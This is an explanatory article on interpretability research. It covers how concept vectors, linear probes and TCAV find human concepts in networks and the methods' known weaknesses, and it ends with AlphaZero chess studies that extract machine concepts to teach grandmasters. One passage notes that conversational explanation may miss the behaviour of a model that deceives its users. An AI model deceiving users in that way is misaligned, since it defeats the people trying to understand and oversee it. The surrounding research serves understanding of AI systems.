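# Matching the concepts AI models use to the concepts people know, and automating the search for them

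## What it means for a person and a network to share a concept

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples or practice. It consists of many simple units arranged in layers, and training sets the strength of the connections between them. Programmers don't specify which categories the network should use along the way. A network that learns to recognise birds may develop something that responds to beaks, or it may rely on a texture pattern that birdwatchers have no word for. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what trained networks compute internally, and much of it involves comparing a network's concepts with people's.

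Researchers do not agree on what a concept is. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) offers a workable definition, which is that a concept is a unit of knowledge. It is knowledge because it helps with some task, and a unit because it contains nothing irrelevant. For example, a person who grasps the concept of a beak can use it to find the beaks on birds. Under the paper's test, something counts as a concept if one person or system can pass it to another and the recipient then gets better at the task. The researchers extracted chess concepts from a game-playing system and showed them to grandmasters.

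A person and a network can use the same word without sharing a concept. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) cites an image classifier that had learned to attach the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf photographs. As long as every wolf stands in snow, that network and a person give the same answers. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made the general point with a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word might mean a rabbit, a stage in a rabbit's life or an undetached part of a rabbit, and everything the linguist has seen fits all three. One way to tell such meanings apart is to try unusual cases, such as a wolf on grass. Researchers can also examine the numbers inside a network, which Quine's linguist could not do with the speaker.

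### Activations, concept vectors and linear probes

A network's first layer turns an input into a list of numbers, the next layer computes a new list from that one, and so on until the last layer produces the output. The numbers at each layer are called its activations for that input. A list of two numbers marks a point on a sheet of paper, and a longer list marks a point in a space with more dimensions. Much of interpretability rests on the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space, called a concept vector. The further an input's activations lie along that direction, the more of the concept is present.

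The bishop pair is a simple chess concept that applies when a player still has both bishops. Suppose a layer computes only two numbers, and four positions produce the following invented activations.

| Position | Bishop pair? | Activations | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | (3, 1) | 2 |
| B | yes | (5, 3) | 2 |
| C | no | (3, 3) | 0 |
| D | no | (5, 5) | 0 |

Neither number alone is enough to tell whether the player has the bishop pair. The first can be 3 or 5 with or without the pair, and the second is 3 in both position B and position C. The difference between them perfectly separates positions with the pair from those without it. Taking that difference is the same as multiplying each activation by the matching entry of the vector (1, −1) and adding the results. For position A, this gives 1 × 3 + (−1) × 1 = 2. So (1, −1) is a concept vector for the bishop pair in this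 tiny layer.

A linear probe is a simple model that finds such a vector from labelled examples. It computes

$$g(z) = \sigma(w \cdot z + b)$$

where $z$ is the list of activations, $w$ is the vector the probe learns, $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With $w$ = (3, −3) and $b$ = −3, position A gives σ(3), or about 0.95, and position C gives σ(−3), or about 0.05: a confident yes and a confident no. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, used probes of this form. They left the network itself unchanged, penalised large weights so that each probe would rely on few activations, and scored it on positions it had not seen in training. The last precaution matters because a real layer has far more than two numbers, and with enough of them some direction will fit almost any set of labels by accident.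 (McGrath and colleagues also use the word "concept" more narrowly than Schut and colleagues do. For them it is any function, fixed in advance by a person, that assigns a number to a chess position.)

Schut and colleagues call the idea that networks store concepts as directions a strong assumption, but one with a "surprising amount of empirical support", because probes and similar tools have recovered complex concepts from networks in many domains. They accept that their method may miss concepts stored in other ways. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024), a review of open problems, cites some evidence that language models represent certain concepts non-linearly. So a network may have a concept even if a probe doesn't find it.

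A successful probe can also mislead. It may have learned a quirk of the labelled examples, and Anwar and colleagues describe work in which probes trained on different datasets gave conflicting explanations of the same output. Even a sound probe shows only a correlation, as McGrath and colleagues say of concept methods like their own. The activations may contain information about the bishop pair that has no effect on which move the network selects.

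### The diagram of M and H

Been Kim, an interpretability researcher at Google, described human and machine concepts as two partly overlapping spaces in an invited talk at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2022. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) credit her for their diagram of this idea in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, the preprint of the chess study. One circle, M, contains the concepts a machine has, and the other, H, contains the concepts people have. The overlap, M∩H, contains the concepts they share. H−M contains the concepts only people have, and M−H contains those only the machine has.

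Kim's example of something in M−H is a move in the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the best professionals in the world. Move 37 of the second game, played by AlphaGo, astonished the commentators. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) recounts that almost all of them said no human would play it, and that DeepMind's engineers put the chance of a human doing so at 1 in 10,000. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply and lost the game. AlphaGo won the match 4–1.

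Move 37 is a good illustration but rather weak evidence. In its account of the match, Google gives the same odds, 1 in 10,000, for Lee's move 78, which won him the fourth game. Lee is human, so a move does not belong in M−H just because it is rare. Schut and colleagues also point out that superhuman play can come from computing power alone, without any new idea. And a single move is not yet a unit of knowledge, because someone would have to work out which other positions call for the same idea. Kim has said that Go players still do not quite know how to generalise move 37. To show that M−H contains teachable concepts, researchers would need a pattern that recurs across many positions and a learner who improves by studying it.

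Kim wanted the overlap in the diagram to be larger. ICLR's *Beyond interpretability*, the abstract of her talk, describes the ultimate goal as a language through which people can learn from AI and be inspired by it. She expected this language to be imperfect, like every language, but still useful. According to AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022), it would probably not resemble any human language, and different kinds of task might need different languages. She required that the language reflect the nature of the machines and expand what people know.

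An experiment by Kim's group, described in the talk, suggests that imperfect communication can still be useful. People played a computer game as a chef in a busy kitchen while a machine gave them advice, some of it wrong. Advice that came with its purpose ("chop tomatoes for the pasta sauce") helped despite the errors, while bare instructions lost more of their value as errors increased. But everyone in the experiment already knew what chopping tomatoes was, and it is harder to communicate an idea that the listener lacks.

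Kim took up that harder problem in a workshop talk in December 2023, transcribed as *Alignment and Interpretability* (Kim, 2023). She compares the problem to explaining the Korean word *jeong*, an affection somewhere between liking and love that is never romantic and grows only with time. A foreigner needs to know a lot about Korean culture before the word makes sense. People and machines have even less in common than people from two cultures do, so she expects M−H to be large. She expects both the brilliant moves and the unwelcome surprises in machine behaviour to come from there.

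Kim also argues that interpretability went wrong by pretending that M equals H. Her main example is the saliency map, a picture that marks which pixels supposedly mattered to an image classifier's decision. In 2018 she and her collaborators found that some of these maps looked virtually the same after they replaced the network's learned parameters with random ones. This is strong evidence against saliency maps but weaker evidence for her claim about M and H, because a method that produces nearly the same map for a trained network and a random one would fail even if the trained network shared every human concept. Kim's other diagnosis, that the field built its tools without a clear goal to measure them against, fits this case better.

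An audience member asked Kim what would happen to the part of M−H that people never learn, since it might contain concepts that matter for safety. Kim replied that M will never equal H, and that even two Koreans don't share exactly the same concepts. She said that some of M may be beyond current human intelligence and that people will have to choose which parts to learn. She has since moved towards having the model teach people. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose conversations in which a language model works out what its user already understands and explains what the user is ready to learn next. They concede that this may miss important behaviour, especially in a model that deceives its users, and that inspecting the network's internals may suit high-stakes uses better. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in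 *Position*, also propose coining new words for machine concepts that have no name.

### The mismatch problem

Anwar and colleagues call the underlying difficulty "concept mismatch". Training rewards a network for doing its task well, but nothing in it pushes the network towards features or ways of reasoning that people would recognise. This is most worrying when the system outperforms people.

The evidence is mixed at best on whether the gap closes by itself as networks improve, as it might if the same concepts are useful to both people and networks. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) surveys research that compares the internal representations of people, animals and machines. One study in the survey found that a network's final-layer activations correlate significantly with how similar people judge two images to be, so there is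 some overlap. But other studies found that better object-recognition models often match human judgments less closely. Some of the mismatch is shallow. In one set of experiments, most vision models matched people poorly, but a learned linear transformation of their activations removed much of the gap.

The mismatch limits supervised discovery, in which researchers start from a concept that people have already labelled and look for it in the network. Probes work this way, and so does Kim's earlier method of concept activation vectors, in which people supply examples of a concept such as stripes. The main shortcoming, according to Anwar and colleagues, is that a search starting from human concepts may never find the network's other concepts. In the four chess positions above, a researcher with labels for the bishop pair finds the direction (1, −1) and stops there. Along the direction (1, 1),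 the same positions score 4, 8, 6 and 10, so something varies there too. It may matter more to the network's choice of move than the bishops do, but researchers can't train a probe to find it without a label.

Unsupervised discovery looks for important directions or units without such labels, so it can find concepts in M−H. Its results depend on which inputs the researchers use, and Anwar and colleagues describe cases in which a single neuron seems to stand for different things depending on the dataset. The results also have no names, and whoever describes them will be tempted to use the nearest familiar idea, which reintroduces the human vocabulary that the search avoided.

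### From finding a concept to using it

Getting a concept from a network to people takes up to four steps, each done by a person or a machine. The first is to find the concept, which means locating the direction or unit that carries it. The second is to name it, or at least describe it. The third is to check that the description is faithful, meaning that it matches what the network computes and doesn't merely sound right. According to Anwar and colleagues, a good test is whether the description lets someone predict how the network will respond to a change in its input or its internals. The fourth step is to teach the concept or put it to use.

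The order of the steps can vary, and some projects skip one. People named the bishop pair centuries before any network existed, and a short rule in a computer program can label the positions that have it. The remaining steps are to find the direction in the network and confirm it on new positions. Schut and colleagues first used an algorithm to find the concepts. They warn that it is hard to name these concepts without oversimplifying, so they mostly did without names and relied on prototypes, example positions that show a concept clearly, trusting grandmasters to pick up the pattern.

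Chess suits this kind of work unusually well. Centuries of books and recorded games give a fair picture of H, so researchers can check a claim that an idea is new to people. Tournaments show who the best human players are, and a quiz on new positions shows whether they have learned anything. The Elo rating measures the strength of both people and programs on the same scale. It rises with wins and falls with losses, by amounts that depend on the opponent, and a lead of 200 points predicts a score of about 76 percent.

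This work centres on AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, which combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. Given a chess position, the network outputs a policy, which is a probability for each possible next move, and a value, which is the expected result of the game. The search explores sequences of moves, uses the network to evaluate the positions they lead to, and uses those evaluations to decide which moves to explore further. The network begins with random parameters and learns entirely from games the system plays against itself. Training adjusts the policy to match the probabilities produced by the search, and the value to match how each game ended. As the network improves, so does the search, which then gives the network better targets to learn from. Kim reports that four hours of this training were enough for AlphaZero to beat Stockfish, a leading conventional chess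 program. Its training included no human games, so it learned any human chess concepts it has independently.

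## Testing a network for concepts people have already defined

The most direct way to compare M with H is to look in the network for a concept people have already named.

### Stripes and zebras

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV. The method lets someone with little knowledge of machine learning check whether, for example, stripes matter when an image classifier labels a photo as a zebra. The classifier needs no retraining, and "striped" doesn't have to be one of its labels.

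The user first collects pictures of striped things (30 pictures per concept were enough in some of the experiments) and a set of random pictures. The user then runs both sets through the network, records the activations at one layer and trains a linear classifier to tell the sets apart. The boundary between the sets would be a line if there were only two activations, and with thousands it is the equivalent of a flat surface. The concept vector is perpendicular to this boundary and points towards the striped side.

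Up to this point TCAV is a linear probe, and it shows only that the activations contain information about stripes. The next step tests whether the network's output depends on that direction. For a zebra photo $x$, the sensitivity to stripes is

$$S(x) = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v$$

where $f(x)$ is the list of activations at the chosen layer, $h$ is the zebra score that the rest of the network computes from them, and $v$ is the concept vector, scaled to length 1. The gradient $\nabla h$ lists how fast the zebra score would rise with a small increase in each activation. Suppose there are two activations, the gradient for one photo is (0.5, 0.1) and the concept vector is (0.6, 0.8). Then $S$ = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.38, so a small push towards stripes would raise the zebra score. For a photo with gradient (0.2, −0.4), $S$ is −0.2 and the same push would lower it. The TCAV score is the share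 of zebra photos for which the push helps:

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{\text{number of zebra photos with } S(x) > 0}{\text{number of zebra photos}}$$

A score near 1 means stripes push almost every zebra photo towards the zebra label, and a score near 0.5 means they have no consistent effect. The score counts only whether the effect in each photo is positive, so tiny positive effects in every photo give a score of 1, just as huge ones do.

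Any set of pictures yields a vector, even a set chosen at random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training many times, typically 500, each time with a new batch of random pictures. A two-sided t-test checks whether the average score differs from 0.5 by more than chance would explain, with a stricter threshold to allow for testing two hypotheses. In one layer of the image classifier GoogLeNet, dots had a high score for zebras, but that result failed the test. Among the vectors that passed, the one for stripes always ranked first.

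Many of the results were unsurprising, such as red mattering for fire engines and huskies for dogsleds. Others exposed associations that the network had learned from its training photos. Arms mattered for dumbbells, and the concept "female" mattered for aprons.

These results are plausible, but that doesn't show they are right, so the researchers also built a test where they knew the answer. They printed captions on photos of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks on them, varying how often a random word replaced the right caption. They then tested the networks on photos without captions to measure how much each one relied on the picture. The TCAV scores closely matched those measurements. The researchers also showed 50 people saliency maps for two of the networks. People correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, compared with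 50% for guessing.

A test on a medical network shows how a person might use such a result. The network graded eye images from 0 to 4 for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that threatens sight. It often graded mild cases as moderate, and TCAV showed that in mild cases it gave weight to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade. The doctor the researchers consulted said she would like to tell the network to give these aneurysms less weight. TCAV helped her see a likely cause of the error, but correcting it would take another method.

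### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

Finding human concepts in a network trained on photos with human labels isn't very surprising. McGrath and colleagues, who included the former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik, chose AlphaZero as a harder test because it was trained without any human games.

The researchers took 93 concepts from the chess program Stockfish 8, counting separate versions for each side and each phase of the game. Stockfish 8 evaluates a position with formulas in which its programmers wrote down human chess knowledge, such as how many squares the pieces attack (mobility) or how well pawns shelter the king. The researchers also programmed 116 concepts of their own, including forks, pins, isolated pawns and whether the opponent threatens checkmate in one move. The computer could then label as many positions as they wanted. They drew positions from 100,000 recorded human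 games, and used up to 100,000 positions to train each probe and 30,000 to test it.

AlphaZero's network has 20 main layers with 16,384 activations each. For every concept, the researchers trained a separate probe at every layer and at many points in a training run of a million steps. Concepts with a yes-or-no answer used the probe from the previous section, and numerical concepts used the same formula without $\sigma$. For numerical concepts the score was

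$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (c - g)^2}{\sum (c - \bar{c})^2}$$

where $c$ is the concept's true value in a test position, $g$ is the probe's prediction and $\bar{c}$ is the average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always predicts the average scores 0. The researchers rescaled yes-or-no scores in the same spirit, so that guessing gives 0 and an accuracy of 75% gives 0.5.

The board already contains everything there is to know about the position. A network can lose some of this information but can't create more, though it can rearrange the information so that a simple formula can read it. McGrath and colleagues give the example of an encrypted image, which contains the same information as the original but is much harder to read. To measure the effect of the network's rearrangement, they also ran their probes on the raw board and on the untrained network, and tried to predict random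 numbers as a control.

Many concepts passed this test. At layer 10, from 64,000 training steps onwards, a probe predicted Stockfish's total score with an $r^2$ above 0.75. For many concepts, accuracy was low in the untrained network. In the trained network, it rose sharply over the first layers and levelled off around layer 10. Probes could also detect whether the opponent threatened checkmate in one move, and their accuracy rose throughout the network. This suggests that the network calculates at least one move ahead even without its search. A second training run from a different random start gave very similar results.

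The researchers also worked in the other direction and tried to predict the network's value output $v$ from a list of human concepts $c$:

$$\hat{v} = \tanh(w \cdot c + b)$$

Here tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1, and each weight in $w$ measures how much one concept contributes to the prediction. By tracking the weights and the probe scores through training, the researchers could tell when different kinds of chess knowledge appeared.

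| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | Material (the value of the pieces) and space began to predict the value output |
| After 8,000 | King safety, threats and mobility began to predict it, weakly until about 32,000 |
| 16,000 to 32,000 | Probe accuracy began to climb for Stockfish's total score and many other concepts |
| 25,000 to 60,000 | The policy adopted standard opening moves |
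| 128,000 | The weights of the pieces neared their conventional values, and accuracy for Stockfish's total score levelled off |

Kramnik provided a check that did not depend on probes. Before he had seen the other results, he studied games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. He thought the version at 16,000 steps valued the pieces only crudely, and it lost all 100 games to the version at 32,000. The 64,000-step version beat the 32,000-step one mainly because it handled king safety better, and by 128,000 steps the network was much better at predicting which attacks would succeed. He found that material came first and king safety later, which agrees with the weights.

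Two systems can evidently have many of the same concepts and still prefer different moves. Early recorded human games nearly always began with the king's pawn, and players widened their choice of first moves over the centuries, whereas AlphaZero began with all moves about equally likely and narrowed them down. Its preferences also varied by chance between training runs. In the Ruy Lopez, a well-known opening, AlphaZero gave the Berlin defence a probability of 92.8% in one run and 5.5% in another.

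### What the chess probes left unexplained

An $r^2$ of 0.75 leaves a quarter of the variance unexplained, and probes did worse on other concepts, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as the player's bishop. This may be because each probe relies on few activations, while a concept can appear anywhere on the board. If one activation per square marks a queen that the player can capture, a probe limited to a few squares will miss many captures that the network represents.

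The researchers found a pattern in some of the positions where the probe's prediction of Stockfish's score was furthest off. In all 12 cases where the prediction was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen, usually in the middle of an exchange. Stockfish calculates exchanges to the end with separate code, so its formula doesn't need to account for them, but AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network must account for the remaining captures. These errors therefore probably reflect a real difference between the two programs. But most errors have no such explanation, and a probe's low score alone can't show whether the network lacks a concept, stores it in a form the probe can't read, or has a slightly different version of it.

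The researchers also tried a search without labels, using a technique called non-negative matrix factorisation. Each square of the board has 256 activations in each layer. The algorithm looks for 36 patterns, or factors, that can be added together in different amounts to approximate the activations of every square in every position:

$$Z \approx \Omega F$$

where $Z$ contains the activations, $F$ contains the factors, $\Omega$ contains the amount of each factor at each square, and no number in $\Omega$ or $F$ may be negative. The researchers then drew the amounts on a chessboard and tried to recognise what they saw. One factor marked the squares that pieces could reach by certain diagonal moves. In the first layer it covered moves of up to three squares, because each layer combines information only from neighbouring squares. A factor in the third layer showed how many enemy pieces could move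 to each square, and another seemed to mark good moves, such as taking an undefended queen.

Here the algorithm found 720 factors across 20 layers and people had to name them, but McGrath and colleagues could not explain most of those in the later layers. Probe accuracy had also stopped rising around layer 10 for most concepts, and the researchers concluded that their list of human concepts described only the earlier part of the network. The later part might be choosing a move or computing something that was not on the list.

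### Do deeper layers contain alien concepts?

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) claim that "early layers think like humans, late layers think like aliens". They studied a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) with 270 million parameters and 18 layers, which plays chess at grandmaster level without search. Their labels came from 1,500 positions that experts had sorted by strategic theme, and they used six of the themes, including centre control and knight outposts. In the early layers, probes recognised some concepts with up to 85% accuracy. By layer 15, accuracy had typically dropped to between 50% and 65%, where 50% is about what guessing gives.

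The researchers also tested the network on Chess960, which shuffles the back-row pieces at the start and so makes memorised openings useless. Strong players labelled 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each concept. When the researchers trained probes on ordinary chess and tested them on these positions, accuracy for knight outposts fell from 83.6% to 72.4% with their best method. They describe a general drop of 10 to 20% and conclude that the network relies more on memorised patterns than on abstract understanding. However, their own results show smaller drops, ranging from about 1.5 to 12 percentage points across six concepts and three types of probe, with an average of less than 8.

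The drop could also come from the probe rather than the network. A probe trained on ordinary chess can learn shortcuts, such as a pawn formation that often accompanies a knight outpost in standard openings, and these would fail in Chess960 even if the network represented outposts well. Training probes on Chess960 positions should show whether this is the cause, and Lomasov and colleagues tried it. Accuracy was often even lower, which they interpret as a sign that these positions are harder for the network. But they had only 40 examples per concept, which is very few for a probe that has to select from 1,024 activations.

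The fall in the deeper layers can also be explained without assuming that the network thinks in alien concepts. Once AlphaZero was well trained, probes could similarly read threats and material imbalance best in its early layers and much less well in later ones. McGrath and colleagues suggested that the network may use the information in a further calculation and then discard it, or may store it in a more complex form that a linear probe cannot read.

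The design of the transformer study makes this explanation more likely. Two of its three probes read only the activations at the place in the input from which the network computes the probability of a move. Near the end of the network, these activations need to contain little more than an evaluation of the move. Information about outposts could have disappeared from them because the network had already used it, or it could still be present at other places. The third probe read all the places and could detect some non-linear patterns, but it performed worse than the simpler probes even in the early layers, so its failure in the deep layers is weak evidence that the information is gone.

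I would therefore assume that accuracy falls because the information changes format or because the network no longer needs it, until someone shows otherwise. That would require finding out what the deep layers compute and establishing that people lack the concept, which Schut and colleagues attempted with AlphaZero.

### Readable but unused

A network does not necessarily use every concept that a probe can read from its activations. *Playing Dumb* (2026) uses probes for 172 concepts to examine Maia-2, a chess network that can imitate players of different strengths. The accuracy of the probes hardly changed between the setting for players rated below 1100 and the setting for those rated 2000 or more, whether the concepts concerned king safety, tactical patterns or the structure of the position. Information about these concepts is therefore still present when Maia-2 plays like a beginner, and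 the difference in play probably comes from how the network uses it.

An alternative is to examine the moves a network favours. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) takes the probabilities a chess transformer would give each move if it stopped at a certain layer, and calculates how much each move would change each of the 93 Stockfish concepts. The average change, weighted by the probabilities, shows whether the network at that layer favours moves that increase, say, king safety. In the middle layers (6 to 10), most of these preferences stayed fairly constant. This method measures behaviour directly, but an increase in king safety may be a side effect of moves favoured for other reasons.

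The strongest test is to change a concept and see how the network responds, but concepts in chess are hard to change one at a time. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen in danger that can't move without exposing its king to check, so moving it to safety changes several other concepts too. Researchers can change the network's activations instead, as TCAV does by an infinitesimal amount in its calculation. A larger change may produce activations that never occur in real positions, and then the network's response means little.

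### What labels cost and what they hide

Once a programmer has written a function that detects isolated pawns, it can label a hundred thousand chess positions with almost no further work. But the function captures a simplified version of the human idea, and McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that Stockfish's evaluation of a position isn't the same as any particular grandmaster's. When no such function exists, people have to do the labelling, as strong players did for Chess960. For pictures, the usual source is Broden, a collection with labels for about 1,200 concepts. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) report in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that a concept has only 50 examples on average.

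Random counterexamples, by contrast, are easy to collect, and Wenkmann and Garreau worked out how much they help. The variance of a concept vector falls roughly in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random examples, so doubling $N$ roughly halves the variance. The TCAV score stays unstable even when $N$ is large, because some photos have a sensitivity so close to zero that a minute change in the vector can flip it from positive to negative. Averaging over many separate runs solves this. But the analysis holds the concept examples fixed, and adding random pictures won't make up for badly chosen pictures of stripes.

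A concept's vector depends heavily on the examples used to train it. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained a single scene-recognition network twice, using two sets of photos from Broden. They trained vectors for 32 concepts on each set and compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The average was below 0.1, so the two vectors for a concept were nearly unrelated, even though each usually recognised the concept well within its own set of photos.

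The same thing happened when the researchers used the photos to label single neurons. Of 123 neurons, 60 received very different labels from the two sets. One neuron was labelled "pool table" using one set and "horse" using the other. The researchers suspect this is because the sets show different things. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12% of one set and 0.5% of the other. They recommend using examples that resemble the network's training data, but concede that there are few large labelled collections to choose from.

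This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to say that a network "has" a concept, because the result partly reflects the photos. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) show that a vector trained on striped objects may also encode red if the two are correlated in the network, or may represent stripes on the left of the picture rather than stripes in general. The choice of counterexamples also affects what a vector means, as the researchers found with a network that classifies skin lesions. They still support using concept vectors, but recommend training them at several layers and checking whether the vectors for related concepts are as similar as expected.

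Ramaswamy and colleagues also found reason to doubt explanations that sound sensible. One method explained the label "bathroom" by the presence of a toilet, a shower, a countertop, a bathtub and a screen door. When the researchers trained simple classifiers for these objects, each object proved harder to recognise than a bathroom. A network is unlikely to identify a bathroom from objects it recognises less reliably than the room itself. More likely, the objects just tend to occur in bathrooms.

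A correct explanation also has to be useful to people. In the same study, 125 people used explanations made of concepts to try to predict a network's output. With eight concepts, they were right about 65% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had only seen example pictures. With 32 concepts, they took much longer on each image and missed more of the concepts in it.

Better labels would help with most of these problems, but a probe would still find only the concepts people chose to test for. McGrath and colleagues call their list of more than 200 concepts a starting point. Kim and colleagues had already suggested finding concepts automatically, and said the concepts of a superhuman network might help people improve their own abilities. Later methods found concepts in pictures automatically by grouping similar image patches.

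## Extracting new chess concepts from AlphaZero

People were already learning from AlphaZero by reading its games, where they noticed habits such as its tendency to advance the pawns at the far left and right of the board. Schut and colleagues object that these readers interpret the games using human chess ideas, so what they find tends to lie in M∩H. The researchers built a procedure that starts from AlphaZero's calculations and needs no list of human concepts. Schut's doctoral thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (2025), describes the procedure in detail. An algorithm produces many candidate vectors, and two automatic filters then discard nearly all of them.

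### Positions where two versions disagree

The researchers had AlphaZero play 1,308 games against itself. Once trained, AlphaZero always plays the same moves from the same position on the same hardware, so they started the games from a wide range of openings. They then compared two versions from late in its training, both stronger than any human player. The versions were 75 Elo points apart (an appendix to the thesis gives 61 points). A 75-point lead is modest and predicts a score of about 61 percent for the stronger version. The researchers kept the positions where the two versions' policies favoured different moves and the choice affected the stronger version's evaluation, which left 3,974.

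The idea is that AlphaZero learned whatever separates the two versions late, so it is likely to be complex. That is reasonable, but people may already know what AlphaZero learned late. AlphaZero did not learn chess in the order people do, and the weaker version may have lacked some concepts that grandmasters have known for a century. The positions are a good place to search for concepts, but whether those concepts are new to people has to be tested separately.

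### From a preferred line to a concept vector

Schut and colleagues call a concept static if one snapshot can show it, such as a car being on a motorway, and dynamic if it takes several, such as the car accelerating. They searched for dynamic concepts because they wanted concepts that explain a plan, and a chess plan unfolds over several moves.

In one position from the study, most players would capture on h5 with a rook and press their attack on Black's king. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to c1, which relieves the pressure on the king. It then regroups its pieces on the other side of the board. This is slow and gives Black time to respond, yet it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. The reason for it must lie in where the whole line of moves leads, because the queen move alone doesn't explain it.

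The researchers looked for such reasons in AlphaZero's search, which records an estimated value and a visit count for each line of play it explores. They paired the line that the search selected with one that it explored but rejected. They used a pair only if the rejected line was clearly worse, with a value at least 0.20 lower (on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win) or noticeably fewer visits. When two lines are about equally good, AlphaZero's choice between them may be arbitrary, with no reason to discover.

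They then looked for a vector along which the preferred line scores at least as high as the rejected one at every step:

$$\min_v \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z^+_t \ge v \cdot z^-_{t,j} \quad \text{for all } t \le T,\; j \le \tilde{T}$$

Here $z^+_t$ is the list of activations after $t$ moves of the preferred line, and $z^-_{t,j}$ is the list at the same depth of a rejected line that branches off after $j$ moves. The length $T$ was 5 or 10 moves, and the last branching point $\tilde{T}$ came five moves before $T$. Using several rejected lines narrows the choice of vectors and makes it less likely that one vector mixes several concepts. If the plan works by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed. AlphaZero's activations alternate between the two players' points of view with each move, so the researchers sometimes used only every second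 position to find concepts that concern one player.

The expression $\|v\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries. Minimising it tends to produce a sparse vector, in which most entries are zero. The researchers use this to implement their requirement that a concept be a unit with nothing irrelevant in it.

As printed, the problem has a useless solution. If every entry of $v$ is zero, both sides of every inequality are zero, all the conditions hold, and no vector has a smaller sum. The researchers obviously did not get zero vectors, so their computation must have ruled them out somehow. However, neither the appendix to the preprint nor the thesis states how; both name only a standard software package for such problems. The usual remedy is a margin, which requires the preferred line to win by a fixed amount:

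$$v \cdot (z^+_t - z^-_{t,j}) \ge 1$$

The choice of 1 is harmless. A margin of 2 would double every entry of the solution and leave its direction unchanged.

Suppose a layer computes only two numbers, and there are two steps to compare. Subtracting the rejected activations from the preferred ones gives (2, 0) at one step and (2, −2) at the next. With a margin of 1, a vector $(a, b)$ has to satisfy

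$$2a \ge 1 \quad \text{and} \quad 2a - 2b \ge 1$$

So $a$ must be at least 0.5. If $a$ is 0.5 and $b$ is 0, both conditions hold, and the answer is (0.5, 0). The vector (0.5, −0.5) also satisfies both and separates the lines by more at the later step, but the absolute values of its entries add up to 1 instead of 0.5. The second activation differs between the lines too, but the algorithm leaves it out because the first is enough to tell them apart.

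In a real layer, a vector can fit by accident even more easily than a probe can. Layer 19, the last of the network's main layers, has 16,384 activations, while a single chess position supplies at most a few dozen inequalities. So if a vector explains AlphaZero's choice in the position it came from, that is hardly evidence that it stands for a concept, and the evidence has to come from other positions.

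### Checking the method on concepts with names

Schut and colleagues first tested the method on concepts with labels, because nobody can tell whether a vector for an unknown concept is right. They calculated a vector from some of the labelled positions and counted how often its inequalities held in the rest. A random vector would satisfy a single inequality about half the time.

| Labelled concepts | Source of the labels | Layer 19 | Layer 23 |
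|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces, such as whether there is a rook on the board | Positions from grandmaster games, and copies with the piece removed | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Strategic themes, such as knight outposts | The Strategic Test Suite, a collection of puzzles sorted by theme | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Stockfish concepts, such as mobility | Stockfish's evaluation code | 0.76 | 0.77 |

Vectors for twelve well-known openings scored even higher, close to 1. The method also needs few examples. For pieces, vectors found from ten examples were often nearly as accurate as those from the full set.

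The scores for Stockfish's concepts average 0.76 but vary widely. At layer 19, White's mobility scored 1.0, while the difference in threats between White and Black scored only 0.4 in one version. Some of the low scores are probably due more to the labels than to the method. The endgame versions of space and of queen placement scored 0.3 at this layer, with identical results for White, for Black and for the difference between them. Such a match would be unlikely if the labels carried any information, so Stockfish probably gives these concepts the same value in every position, which would leave nothing for the method to find.

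The strategic themes are the most relevant test because they are dynamic and the researchers found their vectors in the same way as those for new concepts, by comparing preferred and rejected lines. But the positions for each theme came from puzzles that people had selected to illustrate it. Searching for new concepts is harder because each vector starts from a single position and nobody knows in advance which other positions belong with it. The score of 0.92 therefore shows only that the method can capture a concept when someone has already gathered good examples.

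The researchers also tested whether these vectors affect AlphaZero's choice of move. They changed the activations $z$ in the direction of the concept vector $v$:

$$\tilde{z} = (1-\alpha)\,z + \alpha\beta\,\frac{\|z\|}{\|v\|}\,v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how much of the original activations to replace, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the replacement. The researchers then tested whether this change made the network's top-ranked move correct more often in puzzles on that theme. It could, and the vectors with the highest accuracy on unseen positions brought the largest improvement. This test links the vector to AlphaZero's behaviour, which a probe cannot do.

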